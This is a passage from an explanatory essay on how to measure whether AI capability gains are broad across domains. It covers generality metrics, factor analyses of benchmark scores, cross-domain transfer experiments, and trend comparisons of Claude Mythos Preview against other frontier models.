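Here s is the score in each of n domains. Setting p = 1 gives the ordinary average, and lower values penalize weak domains more. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the nth root. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5 from 58% (its total in an earlier version of the ten-domain scores) to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%. GPT-5's score is therefore more than triple GPT-4's on this stricter measure, compared with about double before.

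These figures depend heavily on how one treats a zero score. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. With a floor of 1%, the result would be 39%.

The choice of domains and weights can matter as much. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives half the total weight to sensorimotor skill and divides the other half among quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning. A system with perfect reasoning but no sensorimotor skill would score 50% under that formula and 80% if all five domains counted equally. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, criticizes existing efforts in general for missing parts of human cognition.

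### Evenness across difficulty

A system may fail because a task is too hard for it or because it never learned that kind of task, and only the second kind of failure makes it narrow. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) gives the example of a pocket calculator, which is general for multiplication even though it fails on numbers too long for its display. A calculator that could multiply only even numbers would not be general.

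*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for generality. In it, ψ(h) is the share of tasks of difficulty h that a system solves, and capability Ψ is the area under this curve. Spread S measures how far the curve departs from a step, in which the system solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it. Generality is 1/S.

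$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh, \qquad S = \sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh - \Psi^2}$$

Here are three systems on a difficulty scale from 0 to 10.

| System | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing above | 5 | 0 | infinite |
| Solves half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Solves nothing up to difficulty 5 and everything above | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

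If all difficulties are equally common, each system solves half the tasks. The system in the middle row might solve all the mathematics tasks and none of the biology tasks, and the formula detects that imbalance without domain labels.

The measure worked well on a test in which 48 people and 12 computer programs continued series of letters. Two programs that relied on arithmetic progressions reached high capability but had lower generality than most people. They solved some difficult series of that type but missed easy series that followed other patterns.

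Which program ranks as most general depends on how researchers measure difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that classify iris flowers by species. A kind of decision tree was the most general when they counted a flower as difficult if its nearest neighbours in the data belonged to other species. A different type of program came first when they measured difficulty by the number of conditions a decision tree needed to classify the flower.

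Researchers who lack an independent measure of difficulty often infer it from the failures of other systems, but the resulting measure can be badly wrong. If every current model fails at a simple visual task, the task counts as hard, so a model that fails at it still looks general.

Generality can also stay the same through a large, broad gain. If a system that solved everything up to difficulty 5 improves to solve everything up to difficulty 8, its capability rises from 5 to 8 but its generality remains infinite.

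### Reliability over many tasks

For Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, generality is a model's expected performance over the whole range of tasks it might face:

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim Q}\left[f_M(t)\right]$$

Here f is the performance of model M on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q gives the probability of each task. The result estimates how reliably the model will handle the next task. In the paper's example, an engineer builds a robot for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The robot would get full marks on a fixed test of the first two sports, but its expected performance is 67% if all three are equally likely.

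This definition cannot distinguish between the four successors in the opening table, because their average gains are equal. Dhar and colleagues recognize that two systems with the same average can differ, since one may fail only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They therefore add a measure of spread, which they credit to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. However, they use a different formula, which measures how far the difficulties of the solved tasks lie from the average difficulty of those tasks.

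Under that formula, a system that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and one that solves only tasks of difficulty 5 to 10 both have a spread of 3.2, so they count as equally general. If the first system learns to solve the harder tasks too, its spread rises to 9.1 and its measured generality falls. The 2021 formula has neither problem.

Dhar and colleagues also argue from learning theory that testing a model on more tasks gives a stronger guarantee about its performance on new ones, with an error bound that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tasks. This helps only if the tests are a fair sample of the tasks that matter, and benchmarks rarely are, because researchers favour tasks that are easy to run and mark.

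### Profiles in place of one score

ADeLe (AI evaluation with Demand Levels), which Zhou and colleagues released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026, uses written scales to rate how much of each of 18 abilities a question requires. The abilities include reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular sciences. A model's profile shows how its success rate changes as the demand for each ability rises.

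The profiles can predict which individual questions a model will get right. The ADeLe Team tested this on 15 models by measuring the probability that a randomly chosen question the model got right had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing would give 0.5. The average was about 0.82 on familiar tasks and 0.80 on tasks outside the data used to build the forecasts.

The team also compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks demand with those their designers meant to measure. For nine of the benchmarks, the two sets did not overlap. Counting benchmark names may therefore miscount the domains a gain covers, since two tests with different names can require the same ability. The people who developed the method also did this evaluation, and the models in it predate the big advances of the past two years. The ADeLe Team is itself calling for new versions of the scales.

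Gains in different domains can also be compared in units of time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates time horizons from public scores on nine benchmarks. For science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the horizons were roughly 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months.

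The computer-use result shows that gains can be even across domains when levels are very uneven. Suppose a new model's horizon doubles from 100 to 200 minutes in programming and from 2 to 4 minutes in computer use. The effective number of domains is 2 if gains are measured in doublings, but 1.04 if they are measured in minutes. Doublings are the better unit here because minutes would make almost any gain look as if it came from programming alone.

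METR cautions that each benchmark's result is noisy. Where only an overall score was available, it had to assume that success falls with task length as steeply as it does on average in METR's own tasks. On video questions, success hardly depended on the length of the video, so METR did not estimate a horizon. Its nine benchmarks omit most of the skills needed in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

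METR writes on its current results page that it expects time horizons for economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a newer test of computer use, gives a reason to doubt that human time is a suitable unit for every domain. Tasks that took people longer also took the models more steps, but the models' success was not closely related to human time, and many tasks that people find easy remained hard for the models.

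A four-axis version of the ECI, also from 2026, estimates four abilities for each model instead of one, directly from benchmark scores. The weight given to each ability varies by benchmark. The axes are fluid intelligence (mainly abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks with many steps), and older question-answering tests. It was better than a single-axis version at predicting scores left out of the fit. It placed the leading models above every human group on the science axis but below human experts on the puzzles.

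Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated fits produced different axes until the developers added two assumptions. They assumed that certain groups of people, such as experts, are at least as good as others on every axis, and that a new model in a family probably improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten fits placed the human groups differently.

The assumption about model families makes breadth hard to measure, because a new model with few scores tends to receive a gain on every axis anyway. No frontier model had scores on the tests that best define the question-answering axis, so an apparent gain there is not evidence of a broad improvement.

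### Saturated tests, duplicate labels and tests chosen for failure

A saturated domain can hide a gain. Suppose a model starts at 50% in three domains, 95% in a fourth and 99% in a fifth, and its odds of success rise by a factor of 2.7 in all five. Its scores rise by 23 percentage points in each of the first three, by 3 in the fourth and by less than 1 in the fifth. Calculated from these score gains, the effective number of domains is 3.3, even though the odds improved equally in all five. Measuring gains by the logarithm of the odds corrects this, but only while the test can still detect an improvement.

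Counting one skill under two labels makes a gain look broader than it is. If a researcher splits mathematics into algebra and geometry and both rise by 50, a gain in one domain counts as a gain in two. The ten-domain score has some overlap of this kind, since Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that advanced mathematics also requires reasoning on new problems. If we treat mathematics and reasoning as one domain and average their gains, the effective number for GPT-5 drops from 5.7 to 4.8.

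Regrouping questions can also reveal a gap in a system's abilities. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe two imaginary systems that both average 62.5% on six tasks. The first looks broader because it scores something on every task, while the second fails two tasks completely. But when they sort the same 24 questions into four domains instead, the first system fails every question in one of them.

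Tests that researchers choose because models do badly on them can make them underestimate or overestimate breadth. METR notes that some visual puzzles were designed to be harder for AI than for people, and may not represent valuable work. A collection full of such puzzles makes a model look more uneven than it is at useful work. Later, fixing one weakness can look like a large gain across a whole domain. On the original OSWorld test of computer use, 75% of the failures came from inaccurate mouse clicks, so better clicking alone could have raised the score substantially.

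Chance adds to the effect because some of a model's lowest scores are partly bad luck. If researchers pick the tests where a model did worst, its successor will tend to score higher on them even if the two are equally capable. Researchers can avoid mistaking this for a broad gain by fixing the domains and tests before choosing which models to compare, and by picking tasks because they matter rather than because models fail them.

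## Why scores in different domains rise together

Broad gains are common because models that do well in one domain usually do well in others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks ranked models, with at least five models in common between any two benchmarks. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

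Scores in different domains could rise together because they depend on a single underlying ability, because scale grows from one generation of models to the next, or because developers work on every domain at once. Researchers have tried to tell these explanations apart by analyzing scores statistically and by training models on one subject and testing them on others.

### How to find a general factor

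A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. The simplest way to look for one is principal component analysis. A researcher starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescales every column so that its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. Each model then gets a combined score G, a weighted sum of its rescaled results z on the K tests:

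$$G = w_1z_1 + w_2z_2 + \dots + w_Kz_K, \qquad w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots + w_K^2 = 1$$

The first component is the weighted combination of scores that varies most across models. Each later component is the combination that varies most while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If all the weights in the first component are positive, a model with a high combined score tends to do well on everything.

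The first component's share of the variance is mostly another way of stating the average correlation. If every pair of tests has the same positive correlation r, the share is

$$\frac{1+(K-1)\,r}{K}$$

Ten tests with correlations of 0.7 give a first component with 73% of the variance. Ten unrelated tests give 10%.

Factor analysis makes room for the peculiarities of each test, such as confusing instructions or mistakes in the answer key. With one factor f, it treats the rescaled score on test i as

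$$z_i = \lambda_i f + e_i$$

where λ is the test's loading, the strength of its link to the factor, and e is everything specific to that test. Two tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.9 should have a correlation of 0.72, the product of the loadings. If no set of loadings reproduces the observed correlations well, the researcher adds more factors. Principal component analysis has no error term, so the quirks of individual tests end up in the components. Factor analysts also often report a factor's share of the common variance, which leaves out the test-specific part, so their percentages are not directly comparable with shares of the total.

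### Why researchers count different numbers of factors

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzes the data behind the ECI. The first component accounts for about half of the variance in scores and has a positive weight on every benchmark. Epoch AI filled in missing scores with estimates from similar models, which may make the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

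Kearns describes two earlier factor analyses. Burnell and colleagues (2023) studied 29 models on tasks from HELM, a large collection of language tests, and found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied 591 models on 12 tests. They found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance, plus a narrower factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. Grouping the tests by categories from the psychology of human abilities did not fit the data.

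More recent studies have found between one and eight factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a single factor that accounts for 75% of the total variance. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) also found one factor, in a sample that counts the same model at different reasoning settings as separate entries. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight, including long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgment, and graduate-level reasoning.

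| Analysis | Models | Tests | Method of choosing the number | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | HELM tasks | Comparison with random data | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Fit of structures proposed in advance | 2 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | 8 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Comparison with random data | 1 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Comparison with random data | 5 |
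| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Comparison with random data | 1 |

Part of the difference comes from the method. Kaiser's rule keeps any component with more variance than a single test, and when there are many tests and few models, many components can pass by chance. A table of random numbers for 60 models and 44 tests would have about 18 such components. Parallel analysis is stricter. The researcher generates random tables of the same size as the real one and keeps only the components with more variance than their random counterparts.

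Sample size also affects which factors a study can detect. In Zhu's sample of 96 entries, the second component needed the variance of 1.57 tests to be distinguished from chance, but it had only 0.91. With thousands of models, chance rarely produces a component with much more than the variance of one test, so Kearns could detect smaller factors.

The choice of tests probably matters most. A leaderboard of difficult reasoning and coding tasks is less likely to produce separate factors than a collection that also includes summarization, dialogue and ethical questions. On Zhu's data, Kaiser's rule also gave one factor. Maimon and colleagues report that their factors held up when they changed the tasks and models, but they do not claim eight is the correct number. The number of factors therefore applies only to the models and tests used, and can't establish how many abilities models have.

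### How much comes from scale and time

Growth in scale can create a general factor even when abilities trade off against each other. Suppose two old models score (20, 30) and (30, 20) in mathematics and law, and two new models, trained with far more compute, score (80, 90) and (90, 80). Across all four models, the correlation is 0.95, and the first principal component accounts for 97% of the variance. This general factor is only the difference between the generations, since within each generation the model that is better at mathematics is worse at law, and the correlation is −1.

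Some of this effect appears in real data. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks with results from many years of models will tend to correlate more strongly, because models far apart in time rank similarly on almost any test. Kearns measured the effect of size across 4,395 openly available models and 19 tasks of logic, language and common sense. For each task, he fitted an S-shaped curve from parameter count to score, then compared the variation the curves left unexplained. With size accounted for this way, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first component's share of the variance fell from about 62% to 49%.

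Parameter count therefore explains some of the agreement between tasks, but less than half of it. Scale as a whole may explain more, since Kearns did not adjust for training data or compute. Two models with the same parameter count can differ in every domain because one trained on far more text.

Kearns's structured capabilities model, which separates scale from capability, consists of two equations:

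$$c_k = w_k \log n + \varepsilon_k, \qquad x_i = \sum_k L_{ik}\,c_k + e_i$$

Here x is the score on a task after a transformation that straightens the S-shaped curve and allows for guessing. The number of parameters is n, w is how strongly capability c responds to size, and L is the loading of each task on each capability. The terms ε and e are errors, so a model can be better or worse at something than its size would suggest.

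An ordinary factor analysis of the same data gave one dominant factor that explained 72% of the common variance. The structured model gave two large factors, which explained 41% and 36%. Kearns concludes that the general factor was largely a stand-in for size. But when he transformed the scores and left size out, the two largest factors explained 41% and 37%, almost the same as in the structured model. The transformation seems to have split the dominant factor, so the structured model's result is weak evidence that the factor was only size.

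Kearns hid one task at a time, estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18, and used those estimates to forecast the highest scores on the hidden task. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for a method based on principal components and 3.56 for parameter count alone. The structured model beat the component method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of the gap in average error came from a single task. Its advantage over parameter count was much larger, because a model's scores on other tasks contain a lot of information that its size does not.

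Developers of frontier models rarely publish parameter counts, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. The largest factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this change runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall, so the true effect could be anything from nothing to very large. Zhu points out that adjusting for release date also removes real progress, because later models have better data and training methods.

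Zhu also hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. On four benchmarks of professional work and tool use, the plain average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation between models, and three factors accounted for 81%. Using several factors also helped slightly on most of the other benchmarks. This advantage appeared with linear methods, which predicted best, but not with methods based on decision trees. A single index therefore misses a small amount of real structure.

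The general factor may have weakened since reasoning models arrived. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed scores on four benchmarks in two periods. The first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. With only four models, random scores on four tests would typically give a share of around 60%. Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

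### The deep and contingent explanations

Even if a general factor remains after adjusting for scale and time, it could be a summary of many separate abilities, just as a stock-market index summarises the prices of hundreds of shares without causing any of them to move. Psychologists have argued over whether such a factor is a summary or a cause since Charles Spearman proposed a general factor of human intelligence in 1904. Krakauer distinguishes a statistical general factor, which is a pattern in the scores, from a causal one, which is a capacity that explains the pattern.

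Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability raises scores on all of them. In the "contingent" world, many separate abilities each need their own work, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve all of those abilities at once.

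AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was better than any human at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models, by contrast, were trained only to predict ordinary web text, but they outperformed specialised systems on a wide range of language tasks. Their developers had not worked on each task separately, so the models' broad success is good evidence for some shared ability.

Epoch AI's second component is evidence for the contingent explanation, though it is only borderline significant and Epoch AI considers it weak evidence. It has positive weights on benchmarks that involve operating a computer or carrying out long tasks, and negative weights on tests of vision and very difficult mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component are all versions of Claude, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and long tasks, and its models did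 not become equally strong at advanced mathematics without further investment. Developers also spend heavily on training tasks for particular industries, which would be less necessary if every improvement carried over to other domains, though these tasks could also teach general skills.

Unusual tests can help separate the two explanations, because developers are less likely to have trained for them. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models adapted versions of three tests that psychologists use on people: completing patterns in a grid, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. The models' overall scores correlated at 0.86 with their averages on 11 standard benchmarks, as the deep explanation would predict, but for the image version of the pattern test the correlation was only 0.09. Both figures are imprecise with so few models, but they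 suggest that general ability carries over better to unfamiliar text tasks than to unfamiliar visual ones.

### What training in one domain does to others

Transfer experiments directly test whether work on mathematics caused the improvement in coding, which correlations between finished models can't show. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, gave copies of a 14-billion-parameter model extra training on mathematics only. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers. Another learned by supervised fine-tuning, which trained it to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions.

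| Test | Before | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |

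Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised every score in the table, but very unevenly. Science rose by 15 points and programming by 11, while medical questions rose by less than 3 and instruction-following by less than 1. The 55-point jump in planning may partly reflect the model learning to give its answers in the expected form, since that score started so low. Training by imitation produced almost the same gain in mathematics but lowered four of the other six scores. Huan and colleagues found that imitation changed the model's internal representations and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did, even on material unrelated to mathematics. Similar gains in mathematics can therefore come with broad gains or with losses elsewhere, depending on how the developer trains the model.

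In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared training on different subjects, using copies of one 4-billion-parameter model and the same learning algorithm. They trained one copy on 5,000 competition mathematics problems, and a program checked the answers. They trained another on 5,000 open-ended conversation requests, and a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer, scored the replies.

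| Test | Before | Trained on mathematics | Trained on conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 43.4 | 43.4 | 49.0 |
| Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

Conversation training improved mathematics and programming about as much as mathematics training did. Mathematics training helped much less with conversation and did not improve the science score. Conversation training did improve the science score, but this gain is not reliable because it disappeared when Yin and colleagues used smaller reward models.

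The nearly identical programming gains are surprising, since the mathematics problems contained almost no programming. Both kinds of training may have drawn out abilities the model had already acquired in pretraining, for instance by making it work through problems more carefully. Most of the gain in mathematics and programming came within the first 1,000 practice requests, which fits this explanation. On MATH500, reasoning errors fell from 27% of answers to about 20% in both copies. Answers with correct reasoning but the wrong format were always below 2%, so the improvement wasn't just a result of better formatting.

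If that explanation is right, these experiments may overstate how much transfer to expect in frontier models. Those models have already had a great deal of reinforcement learning, so further training on mathematics may have fewer unused abilities to draw out. But the experiments used small models, and larger ones could transfer more.

Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) reports on models trained to pick the best of several candidate answers. Training on mathematics improved their choices between computer programs, but training on programs helped little with mathematics. Training also produced smaller gains in programming than in mathematics. The researchers attribute this partly to less reliable feedback, since a faulty program can pass a limited set of tests.

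Mathematics practice improved programming by 11 to 24 points, which would not have happened if abilities were entirely separate. But the medical and instruction-following scores rose much less than they should have if one ability governed everything, so the results fit neither explanation in its pure form.

### How to read a broad gain, and how to test the explanations

Suppose a new model improves in ten tested domains, and nobody has tested an eleventh. If the deep explanation is right, the model has probably improved there too, because one change caused all the gains. If the contingent explanation is right, it may not have improved there unless the developer worked on that domain or a closely related one.

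The explanations also lead to different forecasts. If one ability drives the scores, broad gains should continue for as long as developers can improve that ability. If each domain needs its own data and training, broad gains last only while developers can pay for both in every domain. Epoch AI thinks they could still do so for some time, because they have the money and their methods work in many domains.

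Epoch AI proposes looking for a benchmark that measures something unusual and has not leaked into training data, to see whether scores on it follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the training data contain, so they can't be sure a task is unusual for a model.

A controlled experiment would be more conclusive. A developer could train two copies of a model with the same compute, give both the same new mathematics and programming tasks, and leave all the new biology material out of one copy. Testing both copies on new biology problems would let the developer measure how much of the improvement depends on that material. If biology scores rise by 20 points with the material and 18 without it, most of the gain comes from shared ability, whereas a rise of only 2 points without it would mean that most of the gain came from the biology material. The developer would need to repeat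 this with other domains and at several levels of compute, because transfer between domains may grow with scale.

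## Two sudden improvements tested against the trend

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the company's tests of the model, gives a "large increase in capabilities" as the reason for releasing it only to selected partners for defensive security work. Five months later OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which set records in several domains at once. Both models looked like sudden leaps. Since a new frontier model is nearly always better than the last one, a gain is off-trend only if it exceeds what the earlier rate of progress predicts by more than measurement error.

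### Converting a gain into months

To test for one, a researcher fits a straight line to the scores of earlier frontier models against their release dates, leaving out the new model. Suppose the line rises by b points a year and predicts a score of ŷ on the new model's release date. A model that scores y is then ahead of the trend by

$$\text{months ahead} = \frac{12\,(y-\hat{y})}{b}$$

The earlier models won't have landed exactly on the line either, so the researcher also needs a range in which an ordinary new model would probably fall. The standard 95% range is the predicted score plus or minus

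$$q\,s\,\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(x-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}}$$

Here n is the number of earlier models, s is their typical distance from the line, the x_i are their release dates, x̄ is the average of those dates, and x is the new model's date. The multiplier q comes from the t distribution and is larger when there are fewer models. The last term widens the range as the line extends further beyond the data.

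Epoch AI lists 11 reasoning models that set records on the public ECI between September 2024 and March 2026, from o1-mini to GPT-5.4 Pro. A line through their scores rises by 13.4 points a year, and the scores typically differ from it by 1.1 points. The line predicts a score of 158.8, plus or minus 2.8, for 7 April 2026. A model released that day would have needed a score of about 161.6, two and a half months ahead of the line, to count as above the trend.

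The true range is probably somewhat wider. The formula treats the models' errors as independent, but the models were scored on many of the same benchmarks, and the newest scores are the least certain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-5.4 Pro runs from 156.1 to 161.2.

### Mythos Preview on Anthropic's index

Anthropic introduced the AECI, its version of Epoch AI's ECI, with Mythos Preview. The AECI applies the same method to about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data, and to hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Only a few tests and models link the internal results to the public ones, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores with public ECI scores. The trend line includes only Anthropic models that beat all the company's earlier ones.

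Like Ho and colleagues, Anthropic looked for a speed-up by dividing the later rate of progress by the earlier one, a figure it calls the slope ratio. But it tried three break dates, the releases of the three models before Mythos Preview, rather than estimating the date from the data. The ratio varied greatly depending on the date used.

| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
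|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Most of this difference follows arithmetically from the choice of break date. Suppose the old trend is 15 points a year and a new model scores 6 points above it. If the later line starts on the old trend at the break date and ends at the new model, its slope exceeds the old one by 6 divided by the number of years between the two. With the break a year before the new model, the later slope is 1.4 times the old one. With the break at Opus 4.5, 134 days before Mythos Preview, it is 2.1 times the old one, and with the break at Opus 4.6, 61 days before, it is 3.4 times.

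A ratio of 1.86 is close to the one Epoch AI found for the whole field in 2024, but Epoch AI had about two years of models on each side of the break. With the latest break, Anthropic's later slope depends almost entirely on one new model, so it describes the size of the jump and can't be used to forecast gains of 67 points a year.

To check the result, Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks and models, and it refitted the index at each past release date using only the data available then. The refitting tested whether every new model had looked like a break when it came out. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview appears to be above the trend, though with large error bars, and that the degree of the bend "varies significantly" with changes to the data and method. Most of the benchmarks are too easy to measure the model precisely. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks the greatest uncertainty,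 because a different reasonable selection could give the model's strengths more or less weight.

The distance above the old trend is easier to interpret than the slope ratio because it doesn't depend on a break date. Anthropic reported this distance in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after Mythos Preview. A line through eight models up to Opus 4.6 rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, or about one month ahead, a gap Anthropic considered within the error of the trend.

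Eight models are enough to detect a jump of this size if they lie close to the line. If they were evenly spaced and scattered as much as the models on the public index, the 95% range for the next model would extend about 3.3 points above and below the line. Mythos Preview would be well outside that range and Opus 4.7 well inside it. The conclusion is weaker if the error in Mythos Preview's score is much larger than the errors for earlier models, as Anthropic's large error bars suggest.

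Opus 4.7 doesn't refute the earlier jump, since it scored below Mythos Preview and belonged to a different series of models. But Anthropic's next release did not continue at the new pace. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* similarly places Opus 4.7 almost exactly on the trend line and attributes Mythos Preview's lead to its larger size.

The choice of date matters too, because the trend rises by about 1.1 points a month. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Counting from then would put the model 7.4 points above the line instead of 5.8, assuming the early version was equally capable. Most other models on such charts are dated by their public release. Mythos Preview never had one, but a later release date would have put it closer to the line.

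### Mythos Preview against the whole field

*How good is Mythos?*, an analysis written about four weeks after the announcement, objects that Anthropic's chart leaves out other developers' models. It estimates a public ECI score for Mythos Preview in three ways.

| Method | Estimated ECI | Months ahead | Uncertainty in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published results on Epoch AI's benchmarks | 160.35 | 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
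| A revised set of benchmarks | 161.5 | 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
| Conversion from the AECI | 161 | 1.6 | −1 to 4 |

All three estimates fall within the earlier calculation's range of 156.0 to 161.6, though the second is almost at the top. That estimate is the most sensitive to a single test, since removing the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro would lower it by 0.9 points. Naam also converted the model's score to the public scale and found a less impressive gain than Anthropic's chart suggests, although at least one older model's score in his chart doesn't match the public index.

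Much of the difference between five months and one or two months comes from the comparison group. Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 on Epoch AI's index in February, when the line through all developers' record-setting models predicted 156.6, so Anthropic was slightly behind. Moving from 155 to about 161 in two months was a gain of roughly five months' progress for Anthropic, but part of that gain only returned it to the frontier. GPT-5.4 Pro had already reached 158.6 in March, and GPT-5.5 Pro reached 161.7 16 days after the Mythos Preview announcement.

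In June, Anthropic released a successor that was easier to test. The company describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model, with extra safeguards on Fable 5 so that the public could use it. Fable 5 scored 162.5 on the public ECI, while the line fitted before Mythos Preview predicted 161.1 for that date. The 1.4-point difference is also within the error.

The safeguards may have lowered that score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 handed about 8% of the tasks in one composite index to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and that outsiders could not test Mythos 5 independently. Even so, the public data fit a large jump by one developer better than an acceleration of the whole frontier.

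### How broad the Mythos Preview gain was

How broad an improvement appears also depends on which models are used for comparison. Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on USAMO 2026, an American mathematics olympiad for school students. Earlier Anthropic models scored far lower, but GPT-5.4 had already reached 95%. A model can improve on its predecessor in every domain and still be ahead of the general trend in only a few. *How good is Mythos?* compares the model's scores on individual benchmarks with the best scores from all developers.

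| Test | What it covers | Mythos Preview against the trend |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 10 months ahead |
| SWE-bench Pro | Repairing software, newer problems | 3 months ahead |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert academic questions | 1.6 months ahead |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without web search | Expert academic questions | 1.2 months ahead |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | On trend |
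| CyberGym | Cybersecurity | On trend |

The largest lead is also the least trustworthy. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it found faults in at least 16.4% of the problems, which made a fair score above 83.6% unlikely. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have passed more than half of the faulty problems. The system card says memorization was not the main explanation for its gains on these tests. SWE-bench Pro's designers had chosen material less likely to appear in training data. But Anthropic's detector estimated a higher typical probability of memorization on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, 42% against 35%. Either SWE-bench Pro had leaked into the training data more than people thought, or the detector is unreliable.

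Mythos Preview scored lower than a version of GPT-5.5 on two other tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a varied set of command-line tasks, it scored 82% and GPT-5.5 scored 82.7%. On BrowseComp, which requires finding obscure information online, it scored 86.9% and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 90.1%.

The published estimates disagree most on cybersecurity. *How good is Mythos?* pooled several cyber tests and found Mythos Preview only 0.75 months ahead of the trend, with 2.6 months at the optimistic end of the range. A month later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into a cyber-only version of the ECI. On this index, the model was 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5.

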